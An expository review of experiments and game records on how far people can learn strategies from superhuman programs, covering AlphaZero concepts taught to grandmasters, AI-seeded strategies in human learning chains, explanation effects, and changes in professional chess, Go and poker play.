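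The proof adapts Turing's argument about whether programs stop. In the simplest version, a system A always gives an answer when asked whether a program stops. Someone writes a program G that runs A on the question of whether G itself stops. If A answers that G stops, G runs forever; if A gives any other answer, G stops at once. A safe system cannot answer that G stops, because that answer would be false. It therefore gives another answer, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A to be safe can prove this by the same steps, but A can never answer that G stops. That person has solved a problem that A cannot, so A is not general.

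The result is sound but only weakly challenges the view that checking is enough. It requires perfect safety and counts a system as not general if it fails on a single problem, including one built to defeat it. A system could decline to answer about G and still be better than every human at chess, medicine and engineering. People face similar traps, since nobody can truthfully answer "no" when asked whether their next word will be "no". Panigrahy and Sharan point out that practical systems could rely on looser definitions. They also prove a related limit for systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers.

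Certificates reduce the need for trust. Someone who multiplies Cole's factors doesn't have to assume that he never made a mistake. Likewise, a generally unreliable machine can provide a proof that people, or a simple program they trust, can check line by line. Some true claims will have no proof that the checker accepts, and people can decline to act on those. How much they would lose by this depends on how many good strategies come with proofs, which the theorem does not establish.

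### Three disputed points of fact

The four views differ partly in what they count as "unaided", but three points of fact also divide them.

- **Whether people can learn strong strategies from machines.** The disagreement is over how much of a machine's strength survives in a version short enough to learn.
- **Whether time, paper and organisation make up for limited minds.** Deutsch's argument settles this only in principle, not for a group that has to act before a deadline.
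- **Whether checking is easier than doing.** Christiano thinks it nearly always is, while Yudkowsky denies it for the plans he considers most important. Experiments with human judges and experience with computer-checked proofs bear on this, especially where whoever produced the work had a reason to hide its faults.

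## Tests of whether people can learn a machine's strategy

A direct way to find out whether people can learn a machine's strategy is to let them study it and then test them without the machine. Researchers have done this with a specialist in chess endings, with grandmasters and with more than a thousand people recruited online.

### Two bishops against a knight

In 1983 Ken Thompson completed a table for the chess endgame of king and two bishops against king and knight. Since the 19th century, chess players had believed that the defender could draw by placing the knight in a certain way near a corner. The table showed that the bishops usually win even then, though giving mate or capturing the knight can take up to 66 moves. The table covers about 250 million positions, some 60 times as many as his earlier table for queen against rook.

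John Roycroft, a British specialist in chess endings, tried to master this one in 1984 and 1985. After months of study he won 8 of 10 test positions, but his play was only 38 percent efficient compared with the shortest possible wins. At that rate, a 20-move win would take him about 53 moves, and the usual rules let a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Roycroft had not yet had free use of the table, so this result does not show how well he could have played after unlimited practice with it.

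He won most of the time in that ending, but he did better in an earlier study by Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett, where he played rook against knight in his head without an inaccurate move. That ending has one piece fewer, and its longest win takes 27 moves. Although this is one person and only ten positions, the comparison suggests that the size of the ending mattered more than any lack of talent or effort.

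### Grandmasters and AlphaZero's ideas

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach individual ideas rather than a complete strategy. They first had to find ideas in AlphaZero that people might not already know.

AlphaZero's neural network turns a chess position into long lists of numbers, one list for each layer of the network. The program also searches ahead through possible lines of play. Schut and colleagues assumed that an idea, which they call a concept, corresponds to some way of weighting the numbers in one layer. To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. Let z⁺ₜ stand for the numbers after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for the numbers after t moves of a rejected one. They looked for weights v such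 that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. If this total is at least as high all along the preferred line as along the alternative, the weights may measure something the plan increases, such as the freedom of White's pieces. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many sets of weights can meet these conditions, so they chose the set with the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero.

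The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was rated 75 points higher than the other, so any idea behind its choice had probably emerged late in training. They then put the candidates through two filters.

The first filter tested whether another program could learn each candidate concept. For the student, the researchers used an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's test positions. They trained the student on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

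The second filter tested whether the concept was new. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and extracted basic patterns from the numbers the network computed for each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than those from human games, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both. The filters did not show that people couldn't learn the rejected concepts. Many of the original candidates were ideas that players already knew or that applied to only one position.

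The learners were four of the best chess players in the world. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines of play for the same puzzles, without any description of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

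| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles over the three phases, but each score in the table is based on at most 16 of them. The players' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

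One of the puzzles shows what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, where a pawn could attack it, and brought it back to the grandmaster's square after the pawn advanced. The detour was useful because the pawn's advance weakened the cover around the enemy king. In one continuation, AlphaZero then gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight. That trade normally loses, and it leads to a better position for White here only because the pawn has moved. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four new ones afterwards.

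Nobody has found a good verbal description of this concept. Schut and colleagues roughly describe it as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces, but admit that this may not capture everything. The grandmasters seem to have learned from examples, as chess students usually do.

Other concepts were harder to learn. One was to gain space rather than win back a lost pawn. Schut and colleagues describe a player who found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying this concept, but missed its move in another puzzle afterwards. The player had considered the right pawn advance but rejected it because Black seemed able to keep the extra material with the rook. AlphaZero's calculations showed that the rook was badly placed.

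### What a control group could have shown

Scores rose on 8 of the study's 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain, 0.85 puzzles per concept, is statistically significant. A cruder test that counts only rises and falls gives weaker evidence, because if the two were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about 5 percent of the time.

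Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from learning the concepts. After seeing a dozen solutions with strange, quiet moves, a strong player might start looking for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players of this standard look for such moves anyway. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance, because the puzzles were assigned at random and there were only a few for each concept.

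A control group could have distinguished between these explanations. Its members would have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles of equal difficulty, then tried the same final puzzles as everyone else. Schut and colleagues made this comparison for the programs they trained, but not for the grandmasters. Doing so with grandmasters would have been difficult because few players are this strong and each puzzle takes them a long time.

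The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the last phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as wrong. They also had limited time to study. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. That seems right, because the result makes it likely, but not certain, that the best players can absorb some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas.

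### A strategy that passed from machines to people

A much larger experiment did have a control group, and it also tested whether people could pass on what they had learned. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, recruited 1,155 people online to play a simple game in which they made ten moves through a network of 12 nodes. Each move raised or lowered their score, and they could see only the moves available from their current node.

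Most people looked for moves worth 200 points and went back and forth between them, which earned at most 2,000. The largest rewards, 400 points a move, were in a part of the network that players could reach only by first losing 50 points three times. Someone who accepted those losses could then make seven moves worth 400 each, for a total of 2,650.

A learning program found this strategy in about five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks, far more than a person could try in that time. People hardly ever found it. They avoided losses, and the first players avoided them more as they went through their six practice rounds.

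The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the groups, three of the first-generation players were trained programs instead of people. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a program. They watched that player's moves on four networks, repeated them, and tried each network themselves. They then played four new networks alone, and the next generation could learn from these games.

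Of the 600 people in the groups without programs, one discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the groups with programs, 90 percent of the first learners chose a program to learn from. The strategy survived through every later generation in 9 of these 15 groups, although the programs had played only in the first generation. In the other 6, people learned it, but it later died out.

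However, a generation counted as having the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so its other players may not have learned it. Over the four later generations, people in the groups with programs averaged about 1,840 points, compared with about 1,530 in the other groups. That is clearly better, but 1,840 is far below 2,650 and even below what a perfect short-sighted player could earn on a good network. When asked to describe their strategy, about 40 percent of the later players in the groups with programs mentioned accepting losses, compared with about 2 percent in the other groups. Many people evidently understood the strategy rather than just copying moves.

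### How the researchers made the strategy learnable

The ten rounds of pilot studies used to design the game are as informative as the main experiment. In the first version, people could see the whole network, but they did not find the best strategy and could not repeat it even after seeing it. Next, Brinkmann and colleagues gave people more time and a written version of the solution, and 4 out of 10 reproduced the strategy. In the following round, people got extra practice, but only 2 out of 10 learned the strategy to some extent.

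When the researchers simplified the game, most people could learn the strategy, but some could also find it without help. They then hid the parts of the network that players had not yet reached, so that nobody could work backwards from the large rewards. They also removed networks where accepting losses brought no benefit. In the last pilot, 9 out of 20 people imitated the strategy without error.

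The most useful change was simplifying the strategy. In some early versions, players had to take an exact number of large losses, which they found hard to learn in the time available. In the final version, they could accept a loss whenever the game offered one. This rule needs no counting or looking ahead, and it works on every network in the experiment.

The experiment therefore shows that a strategy can be nearly impossible for people to find in a few minutes and still be easy enough to learn. It doesn't show how common such strategies are, because the researchers adjusted the game until it had one. The failures in the pilots also don't prove that the other versions were beyond human ability. The main study took people about 14 minutes, and someone with a week might learn to count losses too.

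An earlier experiment was less encouraging. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, arranged players in chains of eight, where each person watched the previous player's solution to a network and then had 15 seconds to enter their own. In half of the 1,600 chains, the second player was an algorithm that accepted large early losses, which people usually avoid. The next person did better as a result, but the gain soon disappeared as later players went back to avoiding losses. They copied solutions with large losses less faithfully than other solutions.

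Several differences between these two experiments could explain the results. In 2022 the researchers had tuned the algorithm to score about as well as a person. People also could not choose whom to copy, and each saw only one solution to each network. In 2026 the programs scored far higher, people could see this before choosing whom to copy, and they had several chances to compare their own attempt with a better one. An obvious advantage probably helps a strange strategy survive, but neither experiment varied this factor separately. In computer simulations by Brinkmann and colleagues, a strategy was more likely to die out if learners were bad at telling which players were successful.

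### When an explanation makes learners worse

In the tests described so far, the learners mostly saw examples. Explaining the machine's strategy as well might help them, but an explanation can be too complicated to be useful. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* proposes the cognitive window to predict when an explanation will be too complicated. Like Michie's human window, it has one limit on how much people must remember and another on how much they must work out.

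The first limit is on learning the rules. Ai, Muggleton and their co-authors treat learning as a search through all the possible sets of rules. In their experiment, each rule follows one of four templates and combines up to three terms, each one of two basic notions. That gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possible rules and 32ⁿ possible sets of n rules. Two rules give about a thousand possibilities, four give about a million, and seven give about 34 billion. The theory predicts that an explanation will do harm if there are too many possibilities for the learner to search.

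The second limit is that applying the rules must take less mental work than solving the problem without them, or the explanation will not help. One estimates this work by counting the symbols a person has to handle at each step. For example, a tic-tac-toe position counts as ten symbols, one for each square and one for the board.

The main experiment used a disguised version of tic-tac-toe, because most adults already play the ordinary game well. Players claimed territories on three islands, and won by holding either a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program learned how to win and produced rules that the researchers turned into text and pictures. The rules refer to pairs, where a pair is two of the three territories needed for a win, with the third still free.

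- **To win in one move**, complete a set of three.
- **To win in two moves**, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- **To win in three moves**, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and that leaves you able to win in two moves afterwards.

The third rule looks short in English, but it contains the second one and amounts to seven rules when written out in full.

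The researchers compared 29 people who received the explanations with 29 who did not. Everyone answered 15 questions, trained on 9 more, and then answered rotated and reflected versions of the first 15. Both groups learned the correct answers during training. On positions with a win in two moves, the group with explanations did better than the group without them. On positions with a win in one move, the explanations made no difference, since the rule only describes what people would do anyway. On positions with a win in three moves, the group with explanations did worse.

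A likely reason is that they remembered only part of the rule. When people described their strategy for a three-move win, they rarely mentioned more than one or two of its conditions, and the researchers rated none of the descriptions as high quality. Someone who remembers only "make exactly one pair" will confidently choose bad moves, while someone with no rule may look at the board more carefully.

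The theory fits these results, but the evidence for it is limited. The researchers used answers from the same experiment to estimate how many rules people could learn, so the experiment does not test that limit independently. The 58 people were selected from 90 because their first scores were close to average. Three earlier trials with ordinary tic-tac-toe had found no consistent effect, and a small trial of the island game with students was inconclusive. Still, an explanation could do harm even in such a small game. Van Emden and Vellino wanted programs to give reasons for their moves, but a correct reason is little use to someone who can remember only part of it.

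### Explanations written by language models

In these experiments, people had to turn the machine's rules into readable explanations. Language models can now do this much faster, and Ai, Langer and colleagues tested whether this helps learners in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025). Learners had to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A program had learned to choose the test that comes closest to dividing the possible faults in half.

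Suppose there are eight possible faults. A test that splits them into two groups of four always leaves four possibilities, so it provides one bit of information. A test that separates one fault from the other seven usually leaves seven, and provides only 0.54 bits on average. The researchers scored each answer by comparing how much information the chosen test would provide with how much the best available test would provide.

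The researchers used several language models to interpret the program's rules and write explanations, then checked the best explanations for errors. Those used in the trial came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One group of learners received these explanations, another received short ones by a human expert, and a third studied without any. All three groups practised on circuits and then answered questions about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, all of which can be solved with the same strategy.

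The researchers analyzed 144 people and found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three tasks. The expert's explanations did seem to help the 56 people who had done best on their first question. On circuits, these people scored higher with the expert's explanations than with the language models' or with none. But the researchers looked at this subgroup only after their planned analysis had found no significant difference, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the result.

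Ai and colleagues suspect that the language models wrote too much. The expert gave little more than the rule for choosing a test, while the models' explanations were well organised but long. Three language models, including the two that had written the explanations, rated this style higher than the shorter explanations from earlier experiments, such as the one with the islands. Their ratings were therefore a poor guide to what would help people learn.

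Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may explain things better. They could also answer a learner's questions or adapt to mistakes, unlike the fixed texts in this trial. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an explanation by how thorough it looks, particularly if the judge is also a machine.

### Tutors that teach people how to plan

Other researchers have used computers to improve how people make decisions, not just which moves they choose. Brinkmann and colleagues describe work in which Falk Lieder and others had an algorithm add bonus points to some moves in a planning game, so that the best move in the long run also had the largest immediate reward. People did significantly better with the bonuses, but it was unclear whether the benefit would last without them. This is therefore not yet evidence that people can carry out the strategy unaided.

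Frederick Callaway, Lieder and their colleagues later built tutors that people could learn from and then do without. In their planning tasks, players choose a route without knowing the rewards along it, but can pay a small fee to look at any of them. A computer can calculate which rewards are worth looking at, and in what order. When the rewards differ most at the ends of the routes, it is best to look there first and not spend money on the early steps. The tutor gave people feedback each time they chose what to look at. People who practised with it learned to plan better than people who received more conventional training. They also did better on a harder task, and the benefit lasted.

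This is encouraging, because the tutor taught a method that people could use on new problems. But the method was simple to state and carry out. The computer worked out that it was the best method for that type of problem, and detected every time a learner departed from it.

### Single ideas and whole strategies

Apart from AlphaZero's concepts, people in these experiments learned rules from machines that can be stated in a sentence or two: accept early losses, make two pairs at once, and look at the destinations first. These rules apply to many situations, and people can quickly see that they work. People did not reliably learn rules that required an exact count or had too many conditions to remember.

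AlphaZero's concepts fit this pattern less neatly because nobody can state them precisely. Grandmasters may be able to learn them because they already know so many chess positions that they need only a few examples to see what is different about a new idea. A beginner would probably learn very little from the same puzzles, so what counts as short depends on what the learner already knows.

None of these experiments measures how much of a machine's strength people could learn. The researchers usually looked for something teachable and then tried to teach it. Schut and colleagues discarded nearly all their candidate ideas before showing any to grandmasters, and Brinkmann and colleagues redesigned their game until people could learn the strategy. This makes sense for testing whether such teaching is possible, but the success rate for selected ideas cannot be applied to a program's whole strategy.

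None of these tests taught a whole strategy for a game in which programs far outplay the best people. A program learned the complete strategy for the network game in five minutes. Choosing AlphaZero's move in 7 puzzles out of 12 falls far short of playing like AlphaZero, which has to find good moves throughout a game, including in positions nobody selected to illustrate a concept. Schut and colleagues did not test whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards. Roycroft tried to learn a complete strategy, but only for one five-piece ending.

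Most of the learners who failed had studied for an hour or less, which is too little time to learn a complex skill such as chess or surgery. A fairer test would train one group of strong players on a program's ideas for a year, give a similar group a year of ordinary training, and then have both groups play without computers.

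## What chess, Go and poker players have taken over from machines

Professional players have spent years in conditions close to that test, though nobody assigned them to groups. They can study with programs far stronger than themselves and earn more if they learn from them, but they have to play tournaments without the programs' help. Records of professional games also go back to long before these programs existed.

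### Better moves in the opening

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go. In the second game it made a kind of move on the fifth line from the edge that players learn from childhood to make only on the third or fourth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver of DeepMind, who recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. A later version, which learned without any human games, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. Professionals now study and play these new sequences.

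*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines whether professional Go players also play better, using 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. The researchers used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have played. If those chances are 47 and 50 percent, the move loses 3 percentage points and scores 97 out of 100. After adjusting for differences between players, the researchers found that the average quality of moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

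Players also became more willing to experiment. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that created a sequence not seen earlier in their records. These new moves used to be worse than other moves by 0.61 points on average. Since superhuman programs arrived, the difference has been 0.09 points, because new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

Memorising the programs' moves doesn't seem to fully explain this improvement. About 40 percent of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, and the quality of the other 60 percent rose too. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, although by move 21, 99 percent of games no longer matched the sequence of any earlier game. This is stronger evidence against memorising whole games than against memorising parts of them, because a player can reproduce a learned corner sequence exactly even when the full board position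 is new.

Go professionals' improvement fades as the game goes on. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analyzed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, whose games last 216 moves on average. They came closer to the standard of a superhuman program in the first 50 moves, but not between moves 51 and 140, where they were furthest from it. Similarly, *PGD* (Gao, 2022) found in 98,043 professional games that after 2016 players chose KataGo's preferred moves much more often in the first 50 moves, but only a little more often after that. Openings resemble one another, so players can use what they learn from one game in the next. In the middle of the game, the stones interact in ways that rarely recur, so there may be few general lessons to learn.

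### What the timing can show

The timing of the rise after 2016 is some evidence, though not proof, that AI caused it. In the Korean games, moves hardly improved in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, when players could see only the moves it had made. They improved after October 2017, when the free program Leela Zero appeared. It let players try any alternative move, see the program's reply and see how its estimate of their chances of winning changed.

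Some Korean professionals were doing military service at the time and could not study with the programs. Shin and colleagues report that these players, a rough control group, did not improve. This is the best evidence that the programs caused the other players' improvement, but the soldiers presumably also had less time to practise and fewer strong opponents, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of AI.

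Using KataGo to rate moves could also exaggerate players' improvement, because KataGo learned Go in much the same way as the programs that professionals study. If all these programs overrate a certain kind of move, players who copy it will seem to have improved. This probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since such programs beat every professional.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) found a much smaller effect in 118,348 games played since 1600. AI changed the mix of openings only modestly and briefly. Beheim mainly studied which first moves players choose, not how well they play afterwards. Both results can be true if professionals still start with familiar moves but play better from then on.

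### Leaving more of the board unresolved

A strong player has to decide when to settle a local fight and when to leave it open. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, tried to measure how much players leave open, which they call tension. They calculate it for a position as follows:

1. KataGo estimates who will end up owning each point on the board.
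2. A program divides the board into groups of connected stones and empty areas that both sides are still contesting.
3. The program adds a stone at a random point and records how the estimates for each group and area change. It does this several times.
4. It links groups and areas whose estimates change together, in the same direction or in opposite ones. Links are stronger over short distances, and they also depend on the size of the areas and on how much free space the groups have.
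5. It reduces all the links to one number, the largest eigenvalue of the table of their strengths.

The eigenvalue is large when many parts of the board depend on one another. Suppose there are six groups and every link has a strength of 1. If each group affects all the others, the largest eigenvalue is 5. If the groups form three separate pairs, it is 1, and a player can think about each pair on its own.

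Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves, using about 150 professional Go games for each four-year period. The total was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high. Tension in professional games since 2016 is close to that in Leela Zero's games, which have slightly more in the middle of the game.

High tension is not in itself a sign of skill. Beginners produce even more of it, because they start fights everywhere and leave weak groups behind, and it falls as amateurs rise in rank. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals have moved towards the engines' style rather than just getting better in the old way.

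That conclusion fits the years after 2016 better than the years before. The rise began at about the time of early programs such as Crazy Stone, and Cerioli and colleagues suggest a connection, but professionals had little to learn from Crazy Stone. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) cites figures from earlier research that put its rating at about 2000 when the best human had almost 4000. Something else probably started the rise, perhaps stronger international competition or the growing number of young professionals, and its effect may have continued after AlphaGo. The historical comparison also uses averages from different games and doesn't follow the same players over time.

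Professionals still find these positions hard. Cerioli and colleagues looked only at games that were still close, and counted a move as an error if KataGo judged that it lost more than 3 points. Games typically end with a lead of about 12. Professionals since 2016 made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, but their error rate was 5 to 10 percent between moves 80 and 150 and approached 15 percent between moves 170 and 190. Over the whole period it averaged 4.4 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for a group of computer programs. Some of those programs were no better than amateurs, so the best ones probably have a lower error rate. Without the same figures for professionals before 2016, we can't tell whether players have learned to handle the extra complexity or only to create it.

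### More accurate chess

Chess players have had superhuman opponents for longer. In 2006 the best commercial program reached the rating at which the best human would later peak, and players have been able to train at home against a stronger opponent ever since.

World championship chess games have become more accurate, but this trend began long before computers. Chessdom's *Gukesh vs Ding Liren is the most precise World Championship* reports an analysis by Mehmet Ismail, who used Stockfish to examine every title match from 1886 to 2024. He counted missed points, meaning roughly how much of the expected result a player's mistakes gave away. A player who turns a won position into a drawn one loses half a point, and this can happen several times in a game if the opponent's mistakes keep restoring the winning position. The early players missed more than one point a game. According to ChessBase's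 *Discussion about the level of play at the World Championship match*, the most accurate champion, Viswanathan Anand, missed an average of 0.43. The 2024 match between Ding Liren and Dommaraju Gukesh was the most accurate of all when Ismail published his figures, shortly before it ended.

The data company Mode measured the 2018 match differently and found that the average move was less than a tenth of a pawn worse than the engine's choice. Some of this accuracy comes from the engines, because players prepare their openings with them and then play the moves from memory. Accuracy is also easier in quiet positions than in complicated ones.

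Bilalić and colleagues tried to avoid some of these problems. They analysed 11.6 million moves from games between 1985 and 2021 that involved the top 20 players of each year, the top 20 juniors or the top 20 seniors, and left out the first ten moves of each game. The top players improved gradually as engines became stronger. The correlation between the two was 0.75, but almost any two things that grow over the same decades will correlate. The share of moves that matched the engine's choice rose by only about 2 percent between 1995 and 2010, whereas an earlier study of world champions and their opponents had found a rise of more than 8 percent.

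Junior chess players improved suddenly around 1999, when strong engines became common on home computers. But the internet arrived at the same time and gave them millions of games to study and opponents everywhere. A comparison by Gaessler and Piezunka, described by Bilalić and colleagues, better separates the effect of computers from other causes. In the 1980s, West German players, who could buy chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who generally could not, though the computers helped only players weaker than the machine.

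Bilalić and colleagues expected another jump in accuracy after AlphaZero and similar programs brought a new style of play to chess in the late 2010s. They did not find one among the top players. Accuracy fell in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of the pandemic and a shift to faster games. Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero, began to sacrifice material for long-term activity, and went 125 games without a loss between 2018 and 2020. But his moves had been slightly more accurate, as measured by the engine, around 2012 and 2013. His new style may have helped him by making his opponents' decisions harder, which would not show up in a measure of his own accuracy.

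### Secrets or exact calculation

The weak effect of the new engines would make sense if they used few openings or attacks that people hadn't already thought of. On this view, engines win by doing what good players already try to do, such as controlling the centre, protecting the king and restricting the opponent's pieces, but they calculate the consequences more exactly and almost never make mistakes. Experts can usually understand an engine's move, at least after playing through a few continuations. AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games and still arrived at openings that people had played for hundreds of years.

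*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* gives figures for how varied people's and the program's first moves were. AlphaZero started with no preference among the 20 legal moves, which corresponds to 4.32 bits of uncertainty, and training reduced this to 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely moves. People's first moves became more varied over time. Between 1400 and 1800 they nearly always advanced the king's pawn, so their choices contained only 0.33 bits. By the end of the 20th century, before AlphaZero existed, top players had reached 1.87 bits, equivalent to about four equally likely moves.

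Chess players have taken some ideas from engines. They now advance the pawn in front of the king's rook more readily and are more willing to give up a pawn to restrict the opponent's pieces. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles seem to have learned subtler ideas. But these are adjustments to a game they already understood. An expert who can list the advantages of an engine's move often can't explain why it is better than the second-best move, because the difference depends on a large number of variations that no general idea sums up.

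The argument fits Go less well. Professionals there gave up corner sequences that they had trusted for generations, and their openings improved quickly. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that Go players had more left to learn because no program had been close to their level before AlphaGo. Even in Go, though, people learned the recurring patterns. If the rest of the machines' strength comes from exact calculation, it is the hardest part to teach, since people who know they should calculate more accurately still can't.

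### Poker strategies that fit in the head

Poker players can take over a particular kind of bet or a rule of thumb from a computed strategy, but they cannot memorise the whole strategy. The solution to limit hold'em alone would fill about 70 million volumes, and the no-limit game, where players choose the size of their bets, is far larger.

In 2017 Libratus, a program by a team that included Noam Brown, beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. Every evening the team gave the professionals a record of all the hands the program had held that day, which opponents don't normally see, but the professionals still lost. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown recalls that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Libratus sometimes overbet, putting in many times the pot. Good players had avoided overbets because they associated them with bad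 players who put in all their money for no reason. Overbets have since become much more popular at high stakes, and Brown says that all professionals now train with bots.

A simplified last round of betting shows why overbets work and why they are easy to copy badly. The pot contains $100. Half of Alice's possible hands are unbeatable and half are worthless, while Bob's hand beats only the worthless ones. If Alice never bets, she wins $50 on average. If she bets $100 with all her unbeatable hands and half of her worthless ones, Bob does the same on average whether he calls or folds, and Alice wins $75 on average. If she bets $1,000 instead, she can bluff with ten out of eleven worthless hands, and she wins about $95 on average.

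The proportion of bluffs matters as much as the size of the bet. If Alice bets $1,000 only with unbeatable hands, Bob always folds, and if she also bets it with every worthless hand, he always calls. Either way she is back to $50. But she doesn't need to find the exact fraction of worthless hands to bluff with. Bluffing with eight out of ten is easy to remember and wins her at least $90, about $5 less than the exact fraction would. It is much safer for her to bluff slightly too seldom than slightly too often.

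In real games, Bob may also hold an unbeatable hand. In a computed strategy, a player may bet a certain hand 30 percent of the time and check it otherwise. There are 22,100 possible sets of three shared cards, or 1,755 if sets that differ only by swapping suits are counted as one. Players therefore group similar sets, limit themselves to one or two bet sizes and round off the percentages. They can find out how much they could lose by simplifying if they have the program calculate the best reply to their strategy.

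The limit hold'em program of 2011 lost very little to the nearly perfect strategy, which is good evidence that a computer can simplify a strategy a great deal without weakening it much. But simplified games of that period could still have billions of decision points, so the result is very little evidence about the strategies that professionals keep in their heads. Brown's account doesn't settle how well those strategies work either, because he describes a change in style without measuring how much better the professionals now play.

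### A short strategy that beat the machine

In one case, a person learned a complete winning strategy from a program and then used it without the program's help. Wang and colleagues had trained the program to find weaknesses in KataGo, and described the results in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). The program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

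In this attack, the attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, then gradually surrounds the ring while also playing elsewhere. A good human player would notice the danger, but KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses all the stones in the ring at once.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned the method from records of the attacking program's games. He then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help during play. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which a professional would expect to be enough to beat anyone.

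KataGo's developers and others tried to fix this weakness. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on positions that contain the trap, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

Pelrine's wins show that a strategy can be short, hard for people to discover and strong enough to beat a superhuman program. The strategy depends on a particular flaw in KataGo and would be useless against a professional, so the wins don't show that he had learned how KataGo plays. It also took a strong player to set up the ring in a real game. The wins are still encouraging for anyone who has to face a machine, since finding one reliable weakness may be much easier than matching the machine's strength. The flaw is also a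 reason for some caution about relying on a machine's advice and about research that uses KataGo to judge human moves. Cerioli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### How much of the advantage people have gained

No single percentage can describe how much has passed from the machines to people, but the available figures suggest that it is a small part. In chess, the version of Stockfish that Bilalić and colleagues used had a rating of over 3550, and Carlsen had 2851. By the usual formula, someone 700 points weaker should score

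1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)) ≈ 0.017,

or fewer than two points in 100 games, and nearly all of those would come from draws. The gap is approximate, because engines get their ratings mainly by playing one another. Human ratings also can't show how much everyone has learned, since they don't rise if all players improve together. But after about two decades of training with superhuman engines, the best players are still nowhere near them.

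In September 2020 a 13-year-old professional Go player secretly used an AI program in an online tournament game. Shin and colleagues calculated that each of her first 50 moves in that game lowered her chance of winning by an average of 1.02 percentage points, compared with 2.35 in her other games, so consulting the program gained her about 1.3 points a move. Professionals in general had gained about 0.6 points a move in the opening from studying such programs, less than half as much. The comparison is rough because it sets one player's single game against an average over thousands of others, and the two studies used different programs to evaluate moves. It also covers only the opening, where professionals learned the most. Between moves 51 and 140, the Korean professionals had closed almost none of the gap by 2020.

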